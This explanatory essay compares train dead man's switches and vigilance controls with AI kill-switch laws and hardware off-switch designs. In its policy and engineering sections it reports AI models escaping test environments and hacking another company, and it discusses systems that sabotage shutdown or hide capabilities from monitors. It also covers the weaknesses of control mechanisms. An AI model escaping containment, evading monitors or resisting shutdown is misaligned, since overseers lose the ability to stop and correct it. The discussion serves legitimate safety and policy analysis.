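# The dead man's switch as an analogy in debates about AI kill switches

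## How a dead man's switch works, and how it fails

A dead man's switch is a control that puts a machine into a preset state when its operator stops signalling presence. The best-known example is the sprung handle or pedal in a train cab. The driver holds it down while the train is moving, and if the driver collapses or walks away, it springs up, cuts the power and applies the brakes. Lawn mowers, chainsaws, treadmills and powerboats have similar controls. In debates about artificial intelligence, the dead man's switch has become an analogy for how people might keep the ability to stop an AI system, although the bills on the subject use the term "kill switch", which is a different control. The usefulness of the analogy depends on the details of the original device, including a long record of accidents in which it did nothing.

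### What happens if nobody does anything

A dead man's switch lets a machine run only while a signal, called the check-in, keeps arriving within a set time. The check-in may be steady pressure on a pedal, a button press every minute or a login every week. If it stops, the switch shuts the machine down, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

Unlike a dead man's switch, a kill switch leaves the machine running by default. The emergency-stop button on a factory machine, for example, has no effect until a person or an automatic monitor detects a hazard and triggers it.

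A tripwire acts when it detects a specified warning sign and otherwise does nothing. Melbourne's suburban railway has trainstops, which brake any train that passes a red signal. On 5 June 2001 an empty train passed a red signal at Footscray at about 77 km/h. The trainstop worked as designed, but the train still hit a standing passenger train at about 30 km/h. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained in *Collision between suburban electric passenger train 6369 and the empty express electric* (2001) that a train at full line speed needed at least 275 metres to stop, and the signal stood about 221 metres from the back of the other train. The layout seems to have rested on the assumption that a driver who passed a red signal would at least have slowed for the warnings before it.

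A watchdog timer, which is easily confused with a dead man's switch, monitors a machine rather than a person. A program has to reset a counter regularly, and if the program hangs, the counter runs out and the hardware restarts the system. A missed reset therefore points to a fault in the machine. The resets don't show whether anyone is present, since a computer can continue them for years in an empty building. The command-loss timer on a spacecraft falls between the two devices. It restarts whenever a valid command arrives from the ground. If it runs out, the spacecraft starts trying its backup receivers, because the most likely explanation is a broken radio, not an absent ground crew.

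| Control | What sets it off | If nobody does anything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead man's switch | The check-in fails to arrive in time | The machine goes into its preset state |
| Kill switch | A person or a monitor activates it | The machine keeps running |
| Tripwire | A specified warning sign appears | The machine keeps running unless the sign appears |
| Watchdog timer | The software fails to reset a counter | The machine keeps running while its software is healthy |

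A dead man's switch should put a machine into what engineers call its safe state, the condition in which it does least harm when nobody is controlling it. A design that enters this state when it loses the operator or the signal is called fail-safe. For a train, the safe state is a halt. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so reaching a safe state takes much more machinery than a spring. Since 2019, the Garmin G3000 cockpit system has been able to respond to an unresponsive pilot by flying to the nearest airport and landing.

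The same mechanism can also trigger a harmful action, in which case it is called fail-deadly. A crude example is a bomb that explodes when its holder lets go of a switch. The most extreme is Dead Hand, a Soviet system that allows an automatic or semi-automatic launch of nuclear missiles once a number of conditions hold, even if the entire leadership is dead. A false alarm in Dead Hand could start a war, whereas one on a train causes a delay of some minutes. This is a good reason for a system like Dead Hand to require several conditions at once and never act on silence alone.

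### A control for drivers working alone

A steam locomotive had a second person in the cab, the fireman, who could almost always stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric traction needed no fireman, and interest in dead man's controls grew with electric trams and especially electric city railways. The controls were first widely used on the Birney One-Man Safety Car, a mass-produced American tram.

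The New York subway was already fitting automatic devices to its newer equipment early in the twentieth century. In November 1918, a Brooklyn Rapid Transit train derailed on a sharp curve at Malbone Street, killing more than ninety people. The inexperienced motorman, driving during a strike, took the curve much too fast. A dead man's handle would have made no difference, because he had not collapsed and would have kept his hand on it. The wreck nevertheless pushed the city's railways towards fitting the devices everywhere. A Manhattan borough historian has counted at least three occasions since then when one worked as intended, in 1927, 1940 and 2010.

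In the classic design, the handle is a horizontal bar that the driver turns to set the power. While the driver presses down, a rod under the bar keeps a switch inside the housing closed. When the driver lets go, a spring lifts the bar and opens the switch, which cuts power to the motors and applies the emergency brakes. Many later versions add a short grace period. On the trams at Croydon, in south London, the driver has to press the controller down with a force of 5.5 to 8.5 newtons, about the weight of a 0.6 to 0.9 kg object, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017). If the driver lets go, an alarm sounds for four seconds, and then the tram's strongest brake comes on.

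Those forces are low because a driver has to keep the pressure up for a whole shift, and a stiffer spring causes discomfort and strain injuries. But a limp arm may also supply a force that low.

### Waterfall, 2003

On the morning of 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara, a double-deck electric train, left Waterfall station south of Sydney with 47 passengers, a driver in the front cab and a guard in the rear cab. It accelerated downhill under full power and, about 88 seconds after departure, entered a curve at roughly 117 km/h, where the limit was 60 km/h. All four cars rolled over, killing the driver and six passengers. Nobody had ever switched on the train's data loggers, so the official investigators had to reconstruct the run from signal logs and simulations for their report, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*.

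They thought it highly probable that the driver had become medically incapacitated shortly after leaving the station. A separate Special Commission of Inquiry determined that he had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the static weight of his legs had then kept the pedal set, according to NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*.

In theory, the Tangara's pedal offered some protection against a slumped driver. The driver had to hold it in a central position, and either too much or too little pressure would trigger the emergency brake. In practice, a wide range of force kept it in position. On the crashed train and five others, investigators found that it took 84 to 96 newtons to set the pedal, but that the force could then drop to somewhere between 39 and 54 newtons before the pedal released. They also had three police officers of the dead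 driver's height and build play an unconscious driver in a simulator. He had weighed about 118 kg, and the tests showed that someone over 110 kg with both feet forward on the pedal could hold it in position by the weight of their legs alone. Crossed legs or a shoe caught under the foot heater could also hold it there.

The operator, the State Rail Authority, had known for more than 14 years that the weight of a driver's legs could hold the pedal down. One of its instructors wrote in November 1988 that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal while the train was motoring. In 1991 the manufacturer accepted that this was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. By 2001, however, ATSB had published figures from a 1992 consultants' report that compared the dead weight of men's legs with the force the Tangara pedal needed. ATSB cited the report in discussing the driver at Footscray,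 who had very likely kept his own pedal down without being aware of it. The pedal needed between about 6.5 and 11 kg. The leg of a median man supplied 7.2 kg, and that of a man at the 95th percentile 9.5 kg. By these figures, the problem extended well beyond unusually heavy drivers.

Some drivers were also defeating the pedal by wedging the stick of a red signal flag between it and the desk. Inspectors found wear marks consistent with this in all 29 Tangara cars they sampled at random, though maintenance staff may have made some of the marks. The NSW Ministry of Transport found no sign that the Waterfall driver had wedged the pedal.

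The dead man's switch failed because a dead weight supplied the check-in. The train also had a kill switch of sorts, an emergency brake for the guard. He was the only person able to use it, but he did not do so in time. Nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train, and drivers often exceeded the speed limit on that stretch, so he realised something was wrong only when the usual braking failed to come.

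### Asking for a fresh response

Vigilance control adds to the dead man's switch by requiring the driver to respond at intervals, so constant pressure is not enough. It existed in 2003, but the Tangaras did not have it. In a typical cycle, a waiting period is followed by a warning light, a warning sound and then automatic braking, unless the driver restarts the cycle by pressing a button or by releasing the pedal and pressing it again. *Design of a Fatigue Detection System for High-Speed Trains* describes the traditional Chinese system, in which the driver must press a pedal at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise an alarm goes off, and the train brakes if the driver does not respond within seven seconds.

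The longer the interval between check-ins, the farther a train can run after its driver passes out. At 100 km/h a train covers 27.8 metres a second. If the interval is 60 seconds and the driver passes out just after a check-in, the train runs about 1.7 km before the control reacts. One American freight locomotive then gave ten seconds of lights followed by ten seconds of lights and sound, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Meeting on 2014 Freight Trains' Collision* (2016). Those 20 seconds would add another 560 metres at this speed. Braking at the rate of Melbourne's suburban trains takes about 465 metres more, so the train would stop almost 2.7 km from where its driver lost consciousness. With a plain sprung handle and a four-second alarm, braking would begin after about 110 metres, provided that the driver's hand came off the handle.

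US federal rules deal with this by tying the interval to speed. They call the device an alerter. It monitors the engineer's use of the controls, and if nothing changes for a set time it starts a series of alarms and then stops the train, unless the engineer moves a control or presses a reset, in the definition that CustomsMobile reproduces. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the timing:

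interval in seconds = 2400 ÷ track speed in miles per hour

with a tolerance of ten seconds. At 60 mph the interval is 40 seconds, and at 30 mph it is 80. Multiplying the interval by the speed gives the same answer each time, two-thirds of a mile, or just over 1 km. The rule therefore fixes how far a train may travel between signs of life, give or take the tolerance, and lets the time vary. Below 20 mph the interval is between 110 and 130 seconds. Railways must also test the alerter before a train leaves its initial terminal, by letting the cycle run out and checking that the brakes apply.

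At Waterfall, the driver's last action was probably to apply full power, around 70 seconds before the train overturned. A consultant's study concluded that the type of vigilance control on Sydney's double-deck intercity trains, which adjusts to speed and to the driver's tasks, would have slowed the train enough to save it. A fixed 60-second timer followed by 20 seconds of warnings would have acted too late. The NSW Ministry of Transport pointed out that other trains on other curves could get into trouble in less time than even the shortest cycle takes, and it declined to treat vigilance control as a completely reliable substitute or back-up for the pedal.

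### Responding without attending

A vigilance control detects only whether the operator responds, and people can respond without paying attention. In 1990 two freight trains collided at Sugar Valley, Georgia, after one crew failed to stop at a signal. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked out from tests that the alerter, the train's vigilance control, would have started its alarm cycle as the train approached. The engineer was probably distracted or in a microsleep, a few seconds of sleep, and the NTSB concluded that he could have cancelled the alarm while asleep.

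The SIFA, the German Federal Railway's vigilance device, gave signals that were regular and impossible to miss, whereas a true test of vigilance uses signals that are irregular and can be missed. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) therefore presumed, in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, that a driver could operate the device correctly without sustained attention, and they developed a laboratory design for testing it as the driver's vigilance fell. Drivers may also stop reacting to alarms they hear all day. The US Federal Railroad Administration funded a simulator study of whether this happens between 2019 and 2022, which Ozdemir (2024) reports in *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*.

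The tram accident at Sandilands junction, on the Croydon system, shows that a working dead man's switch may not detect a driver's loss of awareness. Before dawn on 9 November 2016, a tram with 69 passengers came out of a tunnel and entered a 20 km/h curve at 73 km/h. It overturned, as it would have at any speed above 49 km/h, and seven people died. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) judged that the driver had most likely lost awareness of the driving task during an undemanding stretch, and may have had a microsleep. Its engineers tested the dead man's handle afterwards and found no fault, because the driver had kept pressing it. RAIB noted that the weight of an arm can be enough to keep the handle pressed, and that most trams and trains in the world had no device that could reliably detect a loss of awareness.

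Vigilance control might not have helped much here either. The undemanding stretch lasted about 49 seconds, which is shorter than a one-minute interval. The data recorder also shows the controller moving from drive into brake and back within about a second, some 185 metres before the start of the curve. An alerter that resets whenever the controls move would have reset then, whether or not the driver was attentive.

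Sometimes a machine supplies the response that is supposed to come from a person. In August 2014 two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing the southbound engineer and conductor. The NTSB determined that both had fallen asleep. Their locomotive had the 20-second alarm cycle, but it also had a horn sequencer, which repeats the horn pattern for level crossings after one push of a pedal. A safety advisory in the Federal Register (2015) explained that a sequencer could restart the alerter's timer without any action by the engineer. ISHN reported that Christopher Hart, then acting chairman of the NTSB, said the alerters had been treating automated events "as if they had been human inputs". Herrmann's *Technical Bulletin MP&E 18-01, Enforcement Guidance* later gave the Federal Railroad Administration's enforcement guidance on requiring a manual reset.

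People also disable dead man's switches deliberately, usually for convenience. Trains with vigilance equipment have isolation devices so that a faulty unit does not strand them, but a crew can also use these to switch off a working one. The usual safeguard is a tamper-evident seal, which shows that someone has used the device but does not stop them from using it. Powerboats have a kill cord, which despite its name is part of a dead man's switch. It runs from the helmsman's body to a key at the controls, and if the helmsman goes overboard, the key pulls out and the engine stops. Some people clip the cord to the boat instead. If they then fall overboard, the engine keeps running, and people have been killed or lost limbs as a result.

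Since Sandilands, British tramways have moved towards measuring the driver's state directly. Croydon's trams now have Guardian, a device that monitors the driver for inattention. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the safety regulator, accepted the operator's approach of combining alertness monitoring with automatic braking, and reported that the operator's data showed no safety-related incident following a Guardian activation. By a later review, every British tram network had either fitted equipment to control speed and detect driver vigilance or given ORR a dated plan for doing so. The speed control is a tripwire that needs no check-in from the driver. It can brake a tram that is going too fast for a curve whether the driver is unconscious, daydreaming or, like the motorman at Malbone Street, awake but making a mistake.

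## What AI shutdown laws and bills require

California's SB 1047, the federal AI Kill Switch Act and the plan California published in November 2026 all rely on a kill switch rather than a dead man's switch, so an AI system keeps running unless someone orders it to shut down. They differ in who may give the order, how much of a system it stops, and whether anyone has to show beforehand that the switch works.

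### SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on the largest AI models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the bill was formally called, would have required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. A full shutdown meant halting the training of a covered model, and halting the model and all its derivatives where the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

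The bill required developers to have the capability for a full shutdown, so a developer who built the mechanism and never used it would have complied. The closest thing to an automatic trigger was the requirement that every developer write a safety protocol describing in detail the conditions for a full shutdown. A developer could have made a missed check-in one of those conditions, but the bill did not require it.

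The shutdown clause also did not require anyone to test the switch. An independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026, and might have asked for a test. The American rules on alerters are stricter, because a railway has to test the device before a train departs.

The bill required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This implies that stopping a model may not be the safe option when a power company or a hospital depends on it. The bill had no test for weighing the harm of disruption against the harm of letting the model run.

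Cloud companies would also have needed a switch. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. The state had no switch of its own, but the Attorney General could sue for an injunction, or for a penalty if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million.

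### The dispute over open-weight models

The shutdown clause worried people who publish or use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's machines. If the law required them to be able to, no developer could legally publish the weights of a covered model.

*SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that June, rejected this reading. It said that developers needed a shutdown capability only for models they controlled. It added that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models people downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

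I think the critics had some grounds for concern about the June version. According to the committee's summary, a full shutdown applied to "a covered model", but to derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer". The committee could answer that a downloaded copy counted as a derivative and so fell outside the duty. The final bill removed the ambiguity by applying the same condition to covered models. The amendments also broadened one requirement. The June version required cloud companies to be able to stop only the training of covered models, while the final bill required them to be able to stop the running of those models too.

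After the change, the shutdown clause no longer blocked an open release, though other clauses might have. A developer could not make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties. The testing procedure also had to address what other people might do to the model after release. These requirements were probably harder to meet for a company deciding whether to publish its weights. The change also made the term "full shutdown" misleading, because a developer could carry one out while downloaded copies kept running.

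Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes passages of the veto message in which Newsom argued that regulation needed a basis in "empirical evidence and science" and objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" without regard to where and how people used a system. Both objections concern the bill's breadth and the evidence behind it, not kill switches in particular. An expert report for California the next year still avoided a shutdown requirement, according to Slashdot's *California AI policy report warns of irreversible harms*.

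### The summer of 2026

In June 2026 the US government in effect switched off two AI models without a shutdown law. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the models went offline for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The block was temporary. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein objected that the government held enormous power over such models with no coherent rules for when or by what standard to use it.

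A month later OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. Two of its most advanced models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide. By November the governor's office referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

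An agent that breaks out of a test on its own may operate for some time before anyone finds out, and a kill switch is no help until someone does. The guard at Waterfall had an emergency brake within reach but did not know that he needed it. How well a shutdown law works therefore depends heavily on what it does about detection and how soon it lets someone act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The details below come from the July 13 draft that Lieu posted.

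The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security make rules for companies that offer an AI system through a hosted service or similar channel. The rules would apply if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Each company would need to be technically able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down altogether. A laboratory that published its weights and hosted nothing would fall outside this definition, but the department would have to review the definition every year and consider how developers make their weights available.

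The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. The mildest is throttling, which means slowing the system or reducing its computing power. A company could also disable one capability, suspend the system, or move whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. These options make the bill more flexible than SB 1047, which defined only a complete halt. A train has one safe state, but a company running an AI service might reasonably prefer to cut off a model's internet access and leave the rest working.

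The government's own power begins later. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The draft has four kinds:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
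- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last two could let the department step in before anybody was hurt. But all four exclude events during structured testing, and it is unclear whether that exclusion would cover the Hugging Face breach. The models started in a testing environment but had left it by the time they attacked. A government lawyer would presumably argue that the test ended when the models got out, and the company's lawyer could argue that it hadn't. The sponsors could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence on escapes from tests.

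A company under an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and confirm to the department that it had complied, which inspectors would verify. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day. Because the weights would be preserved, the company could restart the model later. The June 2024 version of SB 1047, by contrast, would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order the weights deleted.

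Under the draft, a company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary does not decide within five days. The company can still go to a federal appeals court. As with a dead man's switch, the system stays off if nobody responds, but only after somebody has ordered the stop. The draft would not stop a system because officials or engineers had gone quiet.

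Lieu wanted a quick vote. In CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (August 6, 2026), he pointed out that closed-weight models, which stay on their developers' own servers, were already carrying out unauthorized hacks. These are also the models that a company can most easily stop. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to start again.

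### California returns to the question

Two years after the veto, Newsom issued an executive order on September 18, 2026 that set up a panel of four experts. Their task was to explore how companies and the state could make sure someone could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. He also told state agencies to speed up their work on two new laws on AI auditors.

The resulting report came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it proposes that companies develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the state could use this power when a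 company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down.

That demonstration is the main advance on SB 1047, which required only that a company have the capability. An untested mechanism can fail for reasons nobody thought of. But a demonstration would not show whether the company's staff would notice an emergency or be willing to take a profitable product offline. If they were unwilling, the state could use its reserve power. The report's most relevant proposals for noticing emergencies are independent auditors and cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, though that is still a long time if an agent is attacking other companies' computers.

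In early December these were still recommendations. Legislators could introduce new bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". A bill would have to define an emergency and specify which official decides that one exists.

### Britain declines

On September 11, 2026, the British government rejected calls for a similar "last-resort power" to shut down AI in an attack, and the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or somebody abroad built another, according to the BBC, as relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

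This objection is about how far a government's power extends, and it is weaker for the United States than for Britain. The June order to Anthropic took two models away from users worldwide because the company was American and had to obey. Britain has less leverage over companies based abroad. It could still cut off its own users, which might protect a British bank that had given an agent access to its systems but would not stop an attack from a server in another country. The British government still supports human control as a principle. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 30, 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to unite behind the rule that humans must always retain control over AI systems.

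### Who decides, and what goes off

Critics of the American proposals have concentrated on who would control the switch. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would involve and when it would be justified. The proposals answer these questions to different degrees.

| Proposal | Who can order a stop | What stops | When |
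| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, final bill | The developer, or a cloud company for the computers it rents out | Training and every copy the developer controls, or the customer's rented computers | On conditions in the developer's own protocol |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 13 draft | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | Anything from one account to the whole system | For the company, on evidence of a credible risk; for the Secretary, after a covered incident |
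| California report, November 2026 | The company, or the state if the company refuses | AI systems that officials consider dangerous | In an emergency |

On this evidence, the complaint best fits the California report. The federal draft names the official and lists the triggers, although one of them, "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer", could cover much ordinary software misbehaviour. SB 1047 let developers set the conditions, and they have a commercial interest in defining them narrowly.

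Another objection is that a required shutdown mechanism could make AI systems less secure. A commentary in CyberScoop compares the federal bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let outsiders exploit the same back door. The commentary warns that Congress would be requiring American AI agents to ship with a built-in weakness and telling attackers that it was there. I don't think the comparison is very close. The July draft gives the government no channel into a company's systems, only the power to order the company to act, and a company that hosts a model can already turn off its own servers. The objection is stronger if the mechanism has to work against a model that resists shutdown, because an intruder who took control of the mechanism could take down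 a service that many people depend on.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The column attacks the bill as inspired by science fiction of this kind. But the scenario also shows that a kill switch is useless if the stop command cannot get through, whereas a dead man's switch acts when an expected message does not arrive.

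### "Kill switch" and "dead man's switch" in the debate

No clear example has come to light of a legislator, lobbyist or commentator using the phrase "dead man's switch" about SB 1047 or the proposals of 2026. This is only weak evidence that nobody has, because these bills produced a great many letters and hours of testimony where it could appear. The many uses of "kill switch" don't count as examples, because most people using that term mean it in its normal sense.

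The term "kill switch" sometimes covers dead man's switches too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a kill switch in the strict sense, Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single AI agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials that the agents need. The same article applies the term "ultimate kill switch" to a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid authorization. If the authorization has to be renewed and nobody renews it, the chip stops without an order from anyone.

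## Proposals to make AI stop unless people check in

Proposals to put AI systems under a real dead man's switch range from a timer on a data centre's power supply to a licence that every chip has to renew, but most have not been implemented.

### A timer on the power supply

The simplest design is a mechanical timer that controls the electricity supply to a cluster of AI chips. A staff member has to reset it by hand, say once a week, or the timer cuts the power. A gentler version would keep just enough equipment running to preserve the model's weights, so that the company could restart the model later.

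A dead man's switch stops an AI unless somebody is able and willing to reset its timer, so nobody has to work out what has gone wrong. A tripwire may never go off, because it responds only to the warning signs its designers thought of. Supporters of the dead man's switch sometimes extend the idea to cutting off users when a model shows early signs of breaking down, or making a laboratory halt for an audit after a major incident, but these are tripwires because a specified event triggers them.

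The timer controls only the hardware it is connected to, so it can't stop a copy of the model running elsewhere. It also gives power to whoever holds the key. A sole keyholder could extort the company by threatening to let the timer run out.

### The "All-OK" signal

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, proposed a dead man's switch for every computing device in the world. They assumed that an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system that surpasses humans in many skills at once, could hide on anything with a processor. Each device would carry separate hardware, out of the main processor's reach, that could lock the ASI out. A worldwide radio broadcast or an internet message could trigger this hardware, as with a kill switch. The hardware would also act by itself if a regular "All-OK" signal stopped arriving.

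Making the switch respond to a missing signal is meant to address an old objection to kill switches, that an AI system could kill or bribe the few people authorised to use one. If those people were dead, the signal would stop and the devices would act. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy thought this would help against bribery too, because tampering could also trigger the switch. But a bribed official could keep sending the signal without tampering with anything.

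A device that missed the signal would enter an "ASI Safe Mode", which blocks the ASI but should not noticeably affect the device's owner. If that worked, a false alarm would do very little harm. The mode would require a strict technical separation between people's software and software written by AI, and a basic version of every public service that could run without ASI, neither of which exists. The paper also does not say how often the signal would be sent or who would send it.

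### Chips with expiring licences

Expiring chip licences are much closer to a working design. In a January 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a security module on each data-centre chip would check the chip's licence. A month later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described a scheme in which a regulator would periodically renew the licence and the chip's producer could administer it. A chip whose licence expired would slow down or stop. The paper warned that attackers, or even a misaligned AI system, could misuse a mechanism for disabling chips remotely.

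James Petrie then worked out the details, first for firmware, the low-level software built into a chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), a licence is a small file that names one chip, has an ID number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The regulator signs it with a secret key so that the chip can detect forgeries. The chip counts down the cycles as it works, and at zero it halts and looks for a licence with a higher ID number than any it has used.

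Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, moved the check into the chip's circuits and called it a "deadman's switch". Thousands of small security blocks would each control an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. The process runs as follows:

- When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero.
- The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser.
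- The authoriser returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number, and the block adds to its allowance.
- Every operation uses up one unit. At zero the block stops working, and the chip's results become useless.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

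Petrie chooses a dead man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. This is a good argument, especially for stolen chips. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser would be, but suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement.

The licences in both designs measure work rather than time, so an idle chip could keep its allowance for months. The American rule on train alerters similarly sets, in effect, a distance rather than a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for either work or time as the measure, and notes that a chip with no internet connection could receive its licence on a physical drive. Petrie's firmware design would ideally keep several licences in the chip's memory to prevent needless interruptions, but this lengthens the interval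 between check-ins. A chip holding ten licences, each good for a day's work, could run for ten days after the regulator stopped issuing them.

A chip without a licence need not stop completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives reduced capacity as an alternative to shutdown, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which the chip would fall back to 1% of its performance. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then have the capacity of about 1,000, which is too little to train a leading model but perhaps enough to keep running one.

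An authoriser can renew a chip's licence without checking what the chip is doing, so a runaway model on properly licensed chips would continue until the authoriser found out and refused the next renewal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) refers to this power to refuse renewal when it describes chips that periodically "check in" as a "controllable pause button" for governments. A licence used this way is a slow kill switch, because somebody has to decide to stop the chip and then wait for its allowance to run out.

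### What engineers have built

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and classed off-switches built into chips as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Licences of this kind need on-chip metering, and Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Firmware licences could come sooner because they might work on existing chips, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as very unlikely to be secure against governments.

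*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a small system that comes closest to a working version. It runs a language model on a reconfigurable chip, with a gate between the processor and the accelerator, which does the model's matrix multiplications. The accelerator can start a job only if a separate circuit board has approved that exact job, and each approval works once. In tests, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or sent a second time. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job.

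If the board stopped sending approvals, the accelerator would finish its current job and wait. But each approval covers a job rather than a period of time, so software that had saved up several could presumably still use them in order. More importantly, a single pass of the model takes 210 jobs, too many for a person to approve one by one, so the board has to approve them automatically. Its approvals are therefore no better evidence that a person is present than the horn sequencer was at Hoxie. Turning the gate into a dead man's switch would require a rule that the board stops approving jobs unless a person checks in.

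In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) designed a shutdown circuit for two graphics processors and verified it in their hardware description code. The circuit takes up less than a millionth of a processor's area. It is a kill switch because it disables or slows the processor when it receives an authenticated message from an outside monitor. If the monitor fails, the processor keeps running.

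Kill switches in chips face opposition as well as engineering obstacles. Nvidia has said that its chips contain no "kill switches" and that adding them would be a bad idea, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on verifying the location of advanced chips, would not require the company to add them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring one.

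### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a procedure that makes pausing the default, but only after an alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

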